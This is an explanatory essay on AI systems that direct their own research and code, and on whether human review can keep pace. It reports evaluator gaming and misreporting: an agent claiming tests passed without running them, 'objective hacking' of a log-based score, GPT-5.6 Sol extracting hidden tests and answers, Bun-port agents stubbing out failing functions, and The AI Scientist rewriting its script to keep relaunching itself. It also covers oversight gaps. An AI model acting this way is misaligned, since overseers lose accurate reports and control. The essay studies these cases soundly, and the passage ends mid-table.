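# Self-directed learning systems and the risk of conclusions nobody has checked

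## The argument and the systems it is about

Self-directed learning systems are AI systems that choose their own next step in finding something out, such as which program to write and run, which papers to read, or which data to train on. Most current examples run on large language models, the kind of AI that produces text and code, with tools such as a web browser or a code runner attached. People use them to write software, to search the scientific literature and, increasingly, to carry out research from the initial question to the finished paper. One worry about these systems concerns their speed more than their intelligence. If they produce findings faster than anyone can review them, people and other programs may act on some of the mistakes before anyone has checked them.

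### A run at Purdue

For *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) of Purdue University gave groups of commercial coding agents a scope, either one topic or a whole field, and told them to make correct, useful progress and not to stop. The researchers supplied no scientific ideas. The agents usually began by collecting literature, from which they took their problems and methods. They wrote and ran code to test their claims, and produced notes, paper drafts and some proofs in Lean, a proof assistant (software that checks every step of a formally written proof). A standing rule required an agent with no memory of the work to review each result.

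After a few weeks, the output was 45 potential papers in five areas of optimisation theory and physical science, 22 of them complete drafts, plus eight proposed programmes of laboratory experiments. The subscriptions cost 800 dollars a month. Gusev and Bernal Neira estimate that a full review would take one person about 160 working days, or more than seven months, at three days for each of the 53 items. They have not done the full review, and they suspect the estimate is too low. They found no major scientific error in the part they did check.

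The agents did make errors, but they caught some themselves. One group built a pipeline that computed lower bounds for optimisation problems (guarantees that no solution can do better than a certain value) along with certificates, files of evidence that a separate program can check. The agents reported certified bounds for 269 of 289 benchmark models. A later audit, also by agents, found that the checker had accepted steps it should have rejected, so the agents withdrew the claim and repaired the pipeline. Of the original bounds, 188 survived a recheck of the old records, and a new campaign certified 203. Nobody has shown any of the original bounds to be false, but they had not been properly justified. No person had looked at the work before the agents found the fault, so how reassuring the episode is depends on how far one trusts the agents' future audits.

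An agent is a language model that acts through tools over many steps. An automated research system is an agent, or a group of them, that carries out several stages of research, from question to written result. *Autonomous Research Agents*, a survey by Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), defines such systems by who picks the next action, and excludes those that a person drives with a new prompt at every step. "Self-directed learner" is a wider term for any system that chooses its own next step in learning, including what program to run and what information to seek. It need not involve a language model. For example, a robot called Adam chose and performed experiments on yeast genes in the 2000s, using hypotheses written in formal logic. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) counts Adam as the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge on its own.

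An evaluator is the test, score or judge that determines which of a system's outputs are kept. In the Purdue pipeline, the evaluator was the certificate checker. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes The AI Scientist, a system that also searches the literature and writes its own code. Its evaluator is an automated reviewer that combines five machine-written reviews into a decision to accept or reject. People still picked the most promising outputs at each stage for the manuscripts that the team submitted to a conference workshop.

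An unchecked conclusion is a claim or program that a person or another program acts on before anything independent of its producer has tested it. A wrong draft that sits unused in a folder does not count. The 269 figure would have become an unchecked conclusion if another group had built on it before the audit, assuming the faulty checker does not count as an independent test. Independence comes in degrees, and it is doubtful whether a fresh agent is independent enough, because Gusev and Bernal Neira note that it can share the blind spots of the agent whose work it reviews.

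### How much the system decides for itself

The least self-directed of these systems choose steps within a task that a person has set. A self-driving laboratory, in King's usage, selects and runs physical experiments within a defined domain but isn't asked to judge whether that domain is worth exploring. Similarly, a coding agent may try six ways to fix a bug that a person has assigned to it. In both cases, the reviewer knows the question in advance and can check the answer against it.

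Other systems choose the task as well. *ZGCM-1* (2026), the technical report on an open language model for mathematics and search, includes a scale of autonomy. At the second-highest level, the system plans and iterates within objectives that people define, and at the highest it also identifies the research objectives. The Purdue agents come close to the highest level, since people fixed only the scope. The AI Scientist falls between the two, because a user names the subfield and the system comes up with the ideas. When the machine picks the question, a reviewer must also judge whether the question mattered and whether the literature had already answered it, and the machine's own reading list is a poor guide for that judgment.

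Finally, a system may change its own code, its training data, or the model that will replace it. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts a small case in which The AI Scientist altered the script that ran it, so that the program kept relaunching itself. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) worry about a larger case in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, an Apollo Research report that urges governments to demand more disclosure. They split the delegation of AI research into doing the work, reviewing it and making the decisions, and would consider it complete when AI agents develop their own successors with no human direction, execution, review or authorisation. They say this has not happened. People still set the higher-level directions and make the consequential decisions to go ahead or stop, although Anthropic estimates that its Claude models "led" 26% of its AI research and development work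 in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. When a system can change itself, a check made last month may no longer describe the system running today.

A system need not go through these degrees in order. The AI Scientist, for example, rewrote its own script while working in a subfield that a person had chosen. Different parts of one project can also have different degrees of autonomy. The *ZGCM-1* team rated its own development work and placed experimentation and deployment at the level just below choosing objectives, but it placed the design of learning algorithms at levels where people specify the procedure or approve the important decisions. The degree also depends partly on what the builder chooses. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) treats autonomy as a design decision that need not follow capability, so the same model with the same tools can wait for approval at each step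 or run unattended.

### Wiener's version

The argument about speed is much older than language models. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who named cybernetics, published it in *Science* in May 1960, in a paper titled *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*. Wiener (1960) began by disputing the belief that a machine can produce only what people put into it, and that people can therefore always step in and change its course.

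In his reply, he allowed that people can perhaps, in principle, understand any machine they build sooner or later. But over a limited range of operations machines act far faster than people, and may finish before people understand what they are doing. Human criticism of a machine therefore "may be ineffective until long after it is relevant," even if the machine in no way exceeds human intelligence. Similarly, a driver who understands cars well will still hit a wall if he sees it too late. To help prevent a disaster, people's understanding has to develop in step with the machine's performance.

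Learning makes this worse. Wiener's example was a checkers program at IBM that adjusted the weights in its strategy based on the record of past games. After 10 to 20 hours of playing and training, it could beat its programmer. The programmer knows how the program learns but no longer knows, in any useful sense, why it prefers a given move.

An off switch does not solve the problem either, because the operator also needs to know when to use it. Wiener compared the operator to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand because he cannot sense where his limbs are. His plainest illustration is a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner is bankrupted by unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The factory does not need to be intelligent for this to happen. Wiener's warning to be sure of the purpose we put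 into a machine also involves timing, since it concerns machines whose action is too fast and irrevocable for anyone to interfere.

Arthur Samuel, who wrote the checkers program, replied in *Science* that September. A machine "is not a genie," he wrote in a passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*; it has no will, and any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's or follow from rules the programmer specified. This could all be true without defeating the timing argument, since the bottle factory has no will either. Samuel's later objection is harder to dismiss. In comments on Wiener's work, Samuel (1981) judged the fears "largely unjustified" because computers had spread and done a great deal of good. But he also thought Wiener would have worried even more had he foreseen the recent progress in hardware. The record to 1981 is evidence that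 fast machines need not outpace human criticism, but it is weaker evidence about machines that write their own programs.

### The argument as four premises

The present-day version needs four premises:

1. Output grows faster than the capacity to review it.
2. Some of the output is wrong.
3. People or programs act on some of the wrong output before anyone has reviewed it.
4. Some of those actions are costly or irreversible.

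The claim about growth is an empirical comparison of two rates. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) models a rising rate of claims against the effective bandwidth of human reviewers, and derives that collapse is inevitable as long as that bandwidth stays fixed. In the simplest version, if claims arrive at a rate *R* and reviewers clear them at a lower rate *B*, the backlog after a time *t* is (*R* − *B*)*t*. If the Purdue output took about four weeks, or 20 working days, then each working day of production created about eight days of reviewing for one person. Eight full-time reviewers would have kept up, as would one reviewer with a method that made checking eight times faster. The claim about growth is false wherever review can grow along with output, and the peer-review paper's remedy is to let AI run the audits, for instance by re-executing code.

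Hardly anyone would deny the premise that some output is wrong, so the useful empirical question is how much is wrong, and how badly. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reports a less favorable case than Purdue's, in which human experts rejected both agent-written papers. The agents had received critical reviews but did not rethink their data or methods. They gave too much weight to the one lenient verdict and cited it in their final reports. Gusev and Bernal Neira point out that those agents ran on older models than most of the Purdue work did. The premise matters even if machines are no worse than people, because at the same error rate, ten times the output contains ten times the errors. The premise would be false in any important sense only if serious errors became rare enough to offset the extra volume.

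Much of the disagreement should be about the third premise, because it does not follow from the other two. A backlog harms nobody if everyone waits for it to clear, and academic publishing has long had delays of nine to eighteen months between submission and publication. But Gusev and Bernal Neira released their agents' work without reviewing all of it, and said so plainly. The premise is an empirical claim about people's behaviour, which rules and incentives can change. It is false wherever nothing is merged, published or deployed until it has passed an independent test.

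There are reasons to expect human review gates to fail. Pistillo and colleagues argue that a process runs only as fast as its slowest stage, so each remaining human step holds the process back more as the other stages speed up. They quote an AI company's admission that its teams "may accept code changes they don't fully understand." *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) describes conditions under which review becomes a formality: reviewers or the deploying organisation take the blame for errors, review capacity is limited and grows slowly, and anyone can submit more material with little effort. Once volume persistently exceeds capacity, someone still signs off, whether or not anyone has checked the material.

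The premise about damage is partly empirical. Whether an action can be undone is a question of fact, but people who agree on the facts can still disagree about how much damage counts as serious. The Purdue agents could withdraw the figure of 269 without losing anything. Pistillo and colleagues are concerned with actions such as approving an expensive training run or releasing a model, and King warns that AI scientists could "automate error" and connect their reasoning directly to dangerous physical actions. If every action could still be undone when review finished, the premise would be false and a late correction would be good enough.

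### The oversight gap

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines terms that are useful for asking whether review is falling behind. The paper is about research inside AI companies, but its definitions also apply to other work. Someone has oversight of a process to the extent that they understand it and exercise informed control over it, for example by reviewing outputs for errors. *Oversight demand* is how much oversight the process needs, and the *oversight gap* is the difference between that demand and the oversight the process actually gets. *Oversight capacity* is the ability to oversee, including expertise, staff time and monitoring tools. Capacity limits how much oversight an organisation can achieve but doesn't guarantee any, since a company with able reviewers may decide that using them costs too much.

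Automation can widen the gap in several ways. Machines produce more experiments and code per hour for someone to review, perhaps with more errors in each. Companies may employ fewer researchers, and those who remain may lose the detailed familiarity with the code that helps them sense when something is wrong. Faster progress also makes each decision more consequential.

But Chan and colleagues also consider ways that automation could make oversight easier or less necessary, which Wiener's argument does not really account for. Agents leave far more complete logs of their work than human researchers do. Companies can monitor an agent continuously, which would be impractical and socially unacceptable with an employee, and automated monitoring may come to cost less than human oversight or work better. Researchers who no longer write routine code have time to check things. More capable systems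 may also make fewer mistakes, which would reduce the need for oversight.

These gains are not automatic. Chan and colleagues note that companies may use the hours saved to make AI more capable, which would raise oversight demand again. Logs also help only the people who can see them. Of the 24 runnable research systems that Ding and colleagues examined, 83% had released code, but only 38% had released the random seeds or execution traces that an outsider would need to reproduce a run. The sample is small, and the builders may well see more than they release. Oversight demand is also hard to define because people disagree about how much oversight is worthwhile, so Chan and colleagues track changes in demand rather than its absolute level. The metrics they propose could show that a gap is widening, but not how wide a gap is acceptable.

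## How a system writes, tests and deploys its own programs

Whether review falls behind depends partly on how many steps lie between a request and a running program, and on which of them a person sees. A coding agent asked to fix a bug, for example, starts with a description of the bug, the location of the code and instructions for running the project's tests. It then goes through roughly the following steps, which are much the same when the goal is a faster algorithm or a better agent.

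1. *Task.* A person or another program states what the new code should do.
2. *Candidate program.* A language model writes a program or, more often, a set of edits to an existing one, called a diff.
3. *Execution.* The computer runs the candidate, ideally in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the damage it can do.
4. *Feedback.* The run produces error messages, test results or a score.
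5. *Revision.* The model reads the feedback and writes another candidate, and the cycle repeats, sometimes thousands of times.
6. *Selection.* An evaluator determines which candidate to keep.
7. *Merge.* The chosen code joins the shared code that other people and programs build on, usually through a pull request, a proposed change that someone normally reviews first.
8. *Deployment.* The merged code starts running where it affects users, machines or other software.

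People have the most control at the start and end of this sequence. They usually set the task and supply the evaluator, and they can refuse a merge or hold back a release. Nobody normally looks at the steps from candidate to revision, because they are automated to try more candidates than a person could read. Someone can watch the logs and stop the run, but otherwise the run continues without their approval. If the evaluator misses a mistake, only a reviewer at the merge can still stop it.

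### AlphaEvolve

In evolutionary program search, a computer repeatedly scores a population of programs and adds altered copies of the better ones. AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, uses language models to make the alterations. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues explain in *AlphaEvolve* (2025) that people define what counts as a good solution and the system works out how to reach one. The user supplies a starting program, which can be very crude, and marks the parts the system may change. The user also writes the evaluator, a function that takes a solution and returns one or more scores. To find the largest graph with some property, for example, the evaluator runs the candidate program, checks that the resulting graph has the property, and returns the graph's size.

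The controller begins each cycle by picking a parent program, and a few others as inspiration, from a database of earlier programs. It puts them into a prompt with their scores and any background material. A language model writes a diff, which the controller applies to the parent to make a child. The evaluator runs and scores the child, which then goes into the database for later cycles. The database keeps varied programs as well as the best ones, so the search doesn't spend all its time refining a single idea. The evaluator gives candidates easy tests first, and only the promising ones go on to the demanding tests, which can take around 100 hours of computing per candidate.

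The best-known result concerns multiplying two 4×4 matrices. The schoolbook method takes 64 multiplications of individual numbers. Volker Strassen's 1969 method takes 49, and for 56 years nobody found a method that took fewer and could also be extended to larger matrices. AlphaEvolve evolved a search program that found one with 48, for matrices of complex numbers. The saving compounds for larger matrices, which can be treated as 4×4 matrices of smaller blocks. Multiplying two 16×16 matrices takes 48² = 2,304 multiplications instead of 49² = 2,401, and the number needed for *n*×*n* matrices grows roughly as *n* to the power 2.79 instead of 2.81.

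The system also beat the best known count for 13 other matrix sizes. On more than 50 open problems in mathematics, it matched the best known construction about 75% of the time and improved on it about 20% of the time. Some improvements were tiny, such as one that moved a constant from 0.380926 to 0.380924.

These problems suit the method because their evaluators are very strong. A computer can test a proposed way of multiplying matrices by multiplying it out and comparing the result with the right answer. Novikov and colleagues also rounded every entry to a whole or half number before the check, so that numerical error could not let a nearly correct method pass. With a check like this, it hardly matters that nobody has read the search program, because the 48-step method would be correct even if the program were badly written.

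An automated evaluator can only exclude errors that its author thought to measure, so Novikov and colleagues go too far in claiming that it lets AlphaEvolve avoid any incorrect suggestions from the underlying model. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve, suggests that deciding what to measure is the hard part. It found that experts put significant effort, over many months, into discovering the hidden constraints and scoring rules that best guided the system towards valid solutions. A mathematician may not realise that a condition needs stating until a program scores well without meeting it. Some qualities, such as simplicity, are also hard to write as a formula. AlphaEvolve can use another language model to judge these, but that is a much weaker check than multiplying out a matrix.

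Google has also used AlphaEvolve on its own infrastructure. Novikov and colleagues report that it found a better scheduling algorithm for data centres, simplified a circuit in Google's AI chips without changing its function, and sped up training of the language model that AlphaEvolve runs on. The last of these is a modest feedback loop, in which a model's output helps to build models. Because these components run repeatedly over a long time, small gains add up, and so could the harm from a small undetected fault.

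The method has spread beyond Google. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) names three open-source systems in the same style, OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and DeepEvolve. A fourth, described in *CodeEvolve* (2025), matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks. Anyone who can write an evaluator, even a poor one, can now run this kind of search.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

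Unlike AlphaEvolve, which changes programs that other people want, the Darwin Gödel Machine is an agent that changes its own code. Its name comes from the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical design for a program that rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite will help. Such proofs are not feasible for real AI systems, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with a test. After the agent makes a change, a coding benchmark (a fixed set of programming tasks) shows whether the new version does better. This makes the idea workable, but it no longer guarantees that a change will help on tasks outside the benchmark.

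The experiment started with one simple agent that had two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and overwriting files. The underlying language model stayed fixed, but the Python code around it could change, including the tools and the agent's approach to a task. Every version that still worked went into an archive.

In each iteration, the system chose a parent from the archive. It was more likely to choose versions with high scores and less likely to choose versions that already had many offspring, but every version had some chance of being chosen. The parent read the logs of its own benchmark runs, proposed one new feature, and wrote that feature into its own code. The new version first attempted ten tasks to check that it could still edit code, and if it could, it went on to a larger set. The system discarded versions that failed to run or could no longer edit code, since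 they could not continue the process.

Zhang and colleagues ran this for 80 iterations on each of two benchmarks. SWE-bench contains real faults in open-source Python projects, and Polyglot contains exercises in several programming languages. The agents added features such as editing by line instead of by whole file, and making several attempts at a task and having a model choose the best. The table gives the share of tasks solved.

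| Test | Starting agent | Best evolved agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, selected tasks | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Polyglot, 50 selected tasks | 14.0% | 38.0% |
| Polyglot, all tasks | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| SWE-bench agent, switched to Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench agent, switched to o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench agent, tested on Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Polyglot agent, tested on SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |

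The gain was 24 points on the 50 Polyglot tasks used during the search, but 16.5 on the full benchmark. Some drop is likely whenever one picks the highest of many noisy scores, because the top-scoring program probably got lucky on those particular tasks. A system that kept its best program and reported the score used to select it would overstate its progress, even without cheating.

The gains that transferred to other models and to the other benchmark are better evidence, because the search never used those combinations. They suggest that most of the features were useful beyond one test, although the Polyglot agent gained only 4.5 points on SWE-bench. Self-modification also seems to matter, since the gains soon tapered off when Zhang and colleagues had the original agent make all the changes.

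In the same paper, Zhang and colleagues report gaming of the evaluator in a smaller experiment on made-up tool use. When given a very long input, the model sometimes wrote out a command and its result as plain text without running anything. In one example, it reported that six tests had passed when it had run none. The researchers had the system evolve agents that did this less, and scored each version partly on whether the fabrication showed up in its logs. Some versions fixed the problem, but in a case the paper calls "objective hacking," an agent pursued the score without solving the underlying problem. This was possible because the score measured what appeared in the logs, and an agent could produce a clean log without using its tools honestly.

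Zhang and colleagues warn that if a benchmark leaves out safety, repeated self-modification could make any misalignment worse with each generation. They ran every version in a sandbox with time limits, monitored the changes, recorded each agent's full ancestry, and did not deploy the results. The agents could not change the rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive, so people kept control of the outer process.

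According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), two other systems, Gödel Agent and Hyperagents, can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes another, Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while it works on a task. Because there is no merge step between revising the program and using it, a reviewer has no natural point to step in.

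In 2025, one SWE-bench run took about two weeks and a lot of paid model use, and the best agent still fell short of the best closed commercial ones. Frontier models have since come close to the maximum score on SWE-bench, so the experiment is now valuable mainly for its method.

### One model, three estimates

In June 2026, METR, an organisation that tests AI models' capabilities, showed how much a result can depend on the evaluator's rules. It measures a model's *50% time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The test uses over 100 software tasks that take people from a few minutes to about a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

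METR (2026) detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested in the same setup. METR counts it as cheating when a model raises its score by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that gave the expected answer.

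If these attempts count as failures, which is METR's usual rule, the time horizon is about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. If they count as successes, it is over 270 hours. METR also tried leaving them out, which gave an estimate of 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, but removed all the data for several of the long tasks that mattered most. METR does not consider any of the three figures robust.

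None of the three rules is clearly right. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure may understate what the model can do. Counting it as a success gives credit for finding the answer key. The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, and running the same test more often would not resolve the difference, because the rules disagree on what counts as success. A different test might help, since METR believes that the prompts and the exact wording of the task also affect how often a model cheats.

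METR still concluded that the model was not far beyond the state of the art and could not fully automate AI research. It relied on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied. OpenAI also had the right to review and approve the post. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

In this case, people looked for the cheating and could argue about how to score it. Nobody does this in an unattended program search. If the evaluator has the same flaw, a program that exploits it gets the highest score, the system keeps it, and later candidates may copy it.

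### The Bun port

The steps after selection are easiest to see in a project that reached real users. Bun is a program for running and building JavaScript software, with over 22 million downloads a month. It was written in Zig, a language that leaves programmers to manage memory by hand, and it kept crashing and leaking memory. In May 2026, its creator, Jarred Sumner, had Claude models translate the whole program into Rust, a language whose compiler rejects many memory-management mistakes. Sumner had a stake in the outcome, as Anthropic had bought Bun in December 2025 and he used a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

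Bun's original code had 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year to port it to Rust. The port took 11 days from start to merge and would have cost around 165,000 dollars at list prices. At the peak, about 64 copies of Claude worked at once and wrote around 1,300 lines a minute.

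Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate common patterns, and Claude wrote a guide based on the discussion. He tried the method on three files before applying it to all 1,448. For each file, one copy of Claude wrote the Rust version and two others looked for faults. The reviewers saw only the change, without the writer's reasoning, and had instructions to assume the change was wrong. Another copy then applied the corrections. The first complete version did not work at all, and an early attempt to compile it produced about 16,000 errors. The agents divided up the errors and repeated the cycle, first to fix the compiler errors and then to fix the failing tests.

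Most of Sumner's own work was on the process, watching the output and changing the instructions when something went wrong. Soon after the start, several agents were undoing each other's work with version-control commands, so he banned the commands. Later he asked for all the parts to compile, and the agents began replacing the functions that caused errors with empty stand-ins. This is a small case of gaming the evaluator, since an empty function compiles. They also wrote long comments to justify their workarounds. Sumner caught the problem because he was watching a step that people usually leave alone. He told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within a few hours.

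Sumner merged the port once it passed every test on all six platforms. The tests made over a million individual checks, and because they were written in TypeScript, they did not depend on the language of the program under test. No test had been deleted or skipped, and Sumner confirmed by hand that they were running. He read a lot of the code, but he can't have read all of it closely. The merge added about a million lines, which would take one person about 2,000 hours to read even at 500 lines an hour, a quick pace for careful reading.

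An old, independent test suite had checked the port before anyone relied on it, but the checks missed some regressions (things that used to work and stopped working). Sumner lists 19 known ones, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. One line put a necessary action inside a debugging check. Zig always ran the action, but Rust dropped the whole check from release versions, so a feature that worked in testing broke for users. Another regression came from a temporary value, which a comment in the code described as a stand-in. It cut the number of file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and real projects ran into the limit.

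But the Rust version fixes 128 bugs in the last Zig release and uses less memory. Users are probably better off with it, although Sumner is judging his own project and the 19 regressions are only the ones people have found. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has run on the port since a release of 17 June, about five weeks after the merge. The software developer Simon Willison examined his own copy in July and found the Rust version, which reported a version number that had not yet appeared in a regular Bun release (Willison, 2026). According to Sumner, "barely anyone noticed," although millions of people's machines were running the code before it was officially finished.

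### How large the speed-up is

Sumner says the real alternative to the eleven-day port was never doing it, rather than spending a year on it, so the implied speed-up of more than thirty times is hypothetical. The task was also unusually favourable because there was a working original to copy and a huge set of tests. Figures for a whole company are more informative, and the most detailed ones come from Anthropic.

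Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit share before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In April 2026, Claude shipped over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, a job that the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years. Fortune (2026) notes that Anthropic published these figures while preparing to go public. That gave the company an obvious reason to show impressive progress, so it is useful that the report includes several caveats.

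Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code and not their value. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much as they would without AI. Anthropic expects the true figure was lower, and cites METR research showing that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. It also reports that Claude succeeded on 76% of the most open-ended coding tasks in May, up 50 percentage points in six months, but another Claude model judged whether it had succeeded.

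The steepest rise comes from a test that Anthropic repeats with each new model. Claude gets code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run faster while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a speed-up of 4 times. The test gives the program-writing loop ideal conditions, because the goal, the score and the checks are all fixed in advance. Anthropic warns that the figure depends heavily on how slow the starting code is, and that it does not mean real training runs became 52 times faster. The difference between models is still striking, because they all started from the same code.

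Large gains on one kind of work can leave the total much smaller. If a fraction *p* of a job becomes *s* times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole job becomes

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

times faster. This is Amdahl's law, from computing. Suppose that writing code takes half of an engineer's time and becomes eight times faster. The whole job then goes about 1.8 times as fast, and even instant coding would only double its speed. The half is just an assumption, but it shows how an eightfold rise in code and a less than twofold rise in progress could both be true.

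The size of the gains therefore depends on the work other than coding, especially deciding what to try. In one Anthropic experiment, Claude agents studied whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the worst and best possible results, compared with 23% for two human researchers in about a week. The agents worked for a combined 800 hours and used about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

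Anthropic also looked at 129 moments when a researcher was known to have chosen badly, and asked models what they would have done next. A Claude judge that knew how each session ended preferred the best model's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 51% for the best model in November 2025. On 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The models are getting better at this sort of judgement, but the 20% figure makes it hard to argue that they should replace the researchers.

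Anthropic later estimated that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026. This estimate bears more directly on this question than counts of code do, because it is about who steers the work. But it is the company's assessment of itself, and it does not translate into a rate of progress, because the 26% could be the easiest work or work that nobody would have done otherwise, like the Bun port.

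This evidence makes it very likely that writing and testing code has become faster, at least where good tests exist. It is much weaker evidence that research as a whole has sped up by a similar factor. Even if progress has grown less than code output, reviewers still have more to read, because they have to read each line whether or not it was worth writing. Eight times as many lines for twice the progress would mean four times as much reading per unit of progress. Anthropic says human code review has already become a bottleneck at the company.

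## How a system chooses what to learn from

A self-directed learner picks at least some of its own data, and a finished program or report rarely shows what the system passed over. A reviewer therefore has to consider what went into the output as well as the output itself. The four main ways a system can choose are by asking for labels on particular examples, seeking out unfamiliar situations, writing its own training tasks, and searching for documents.

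### Active learning and exploration bonuses

In active learning, the learner picks the examples it wants labelled or the experiments it wants run. Its inputs are a partly trained model and a pool of unlabelled examples, and its output is a request for a label. Suppose a hospital has a million X-rays and a radiologist with time to label 1,000 of them. If the radiologist labels a random 1,000, much of the work will go into X-rays that the model already classifies correctly. A common alternative is to query the example with the highest *predictive entropy*, a measure of how unsure the model is. If the model gives each possible label *y* a probability *p*(*y*|*x*) for the example *x*, the entropy is

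*H*(*x*) = −Σ *p*(*y*|*x*) log₂ *p*(*y*|*x*),

where the sum runs over all the labels. With two labels, a 50–50 prediction has an entropy of 1 bit, which is the maximum, and a 90–10 prediction has about 0.47 bits. The learner therefore sends the 50–50 X-ray to the radiologist, retrains on the answer, and repeats the process.

This rule can fail in two ways. The model's prediction for a blurry X-ray may stay at 50–50 however many labels the radiologist supplies, so the learner can use up its labeling budget on images that teach it nothing. And if the model is confidently wrong about some type of X-ray, those images have low entropy, so the learner doesn't select them. The second failure is more worrying because the rule skips the errors that most need correcting.

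Exploration bonuses come from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. The system uses the current situation and a record of past ones to choose its next action. A simple version adds β/√*N* to the reward, where *N* is the number of times the system has been in that situation and β sets how much weight novelty gets. By the 100th visit, the bonus is a tenth of what it was on the first. Other versions reward the system for reaching situations it predicted badly. This can trap it in front of a screen of random static, since static never becomes predictable.

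*Software²*, a 2023 essay in The Gradient by the AI researcher Minqi Jiang, points out that both methods usually choose from a fixed dataset or simulator, whereas the real world has no fixed list of tasks. Jiang wants systems to search all possible training data for whatever would teach them most, but he accepts that much of what they could learn is irrelevant to people's needs. Designers can keep the search close to realistic tasks, but they may then exclude strange tasks that would have been useful stepping stones. The essay leaves open how tightly to constrain the search.

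### Absolute Zero

A system that writes its own training tasks needs a model and some way of checking answers. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had a single language model both set and solve programming problems. Each problem involves a program, an input, and the resulting output. The model has to work out the missing piece, which may be the output, a possible input, or the program. The only example they supplied at the start was a program that returns its input.

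When the model proposes a program and an input, Python runs them to find the correct answer. The system rejects programs that crash, use certain risky packages, or give different outputs on two runs. The solver then attempts the problem several times. The proposer's reward is zero if every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, and otherwise 1 − *r*, where *r* is the share of attempts that succeed. A problem that the solver gets right once in eight attempts gives the proposer 0.875, and one that it gets right half the time gives 0.5. The formula gives the highest rewards for problems that the solver rarely solves, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as rewarding moderate difficulty.

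The best-known version of Absolute Zero started from a coding model with 7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. Its average score on coding and mathematics benchmarks rose from 40.2 to 50.4, 1.8 points above the best comparable model trained on problems that people had curated. Most of the gain was in mathematics, where the score rose from 23.9 to 39.1 even though the model had practised only on code. Larger models gained more than smaller ones. The "zero" refers only to the extra training, since the original model had already learned from a great deal of human text and code. In one comparison, on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, Absolute Zero gained 3.2 points, less than the 4.5 gained by a method that used mathematics problems curated by people.

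It is less clear how much the model's choice of problems contributed. In a test on another 7-billion-parameter model, the full system scored 46.8. When Zhao and colleagues prompted the proposer for problems without training it, the score fell only to 45.4. The proposer normally saw its own past problems, with an instruction to write something different. When they stopped showing it those problems, the score fell to 43.8. Variety seems to have mattered more than training the proposer to judge difficulty, although the differences are small and come from one model.

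Python is a strong evaluator here because it works out each answer by running the code, but it also limits what the model can study. The researchers excluded programs with random behaviour because their answers would have been harder to check. The system does not test whether a problem is worth solving, and the evaluator did not judge the reasoning behind an answer. The Llama version once wrote that its aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans." One odd passage is weak evidence of how a model would behave, but Zhao and colleagues took it seriously enough to say that such systems still need oversight.

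### SEAL

A model can also rewrite existing material before training on it. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called SEAL that does this with two nested loops. Given a new passage of text, the model writes a *self-edit*, in this case a list of statements that restate the passage or follow from it. The inner loop retrains the model on the self-edit and then tests it on questions about the passage, without showing it the passage again. The outer loop tries several self-edits and trains the model to write self-edits more like the one that led to the best score.

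The table gives the share of questions the model answered correctly after it trained on one passage at a time or on 200 passages together.

| Training material | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| Passage only | 33.5% | 32.2% |
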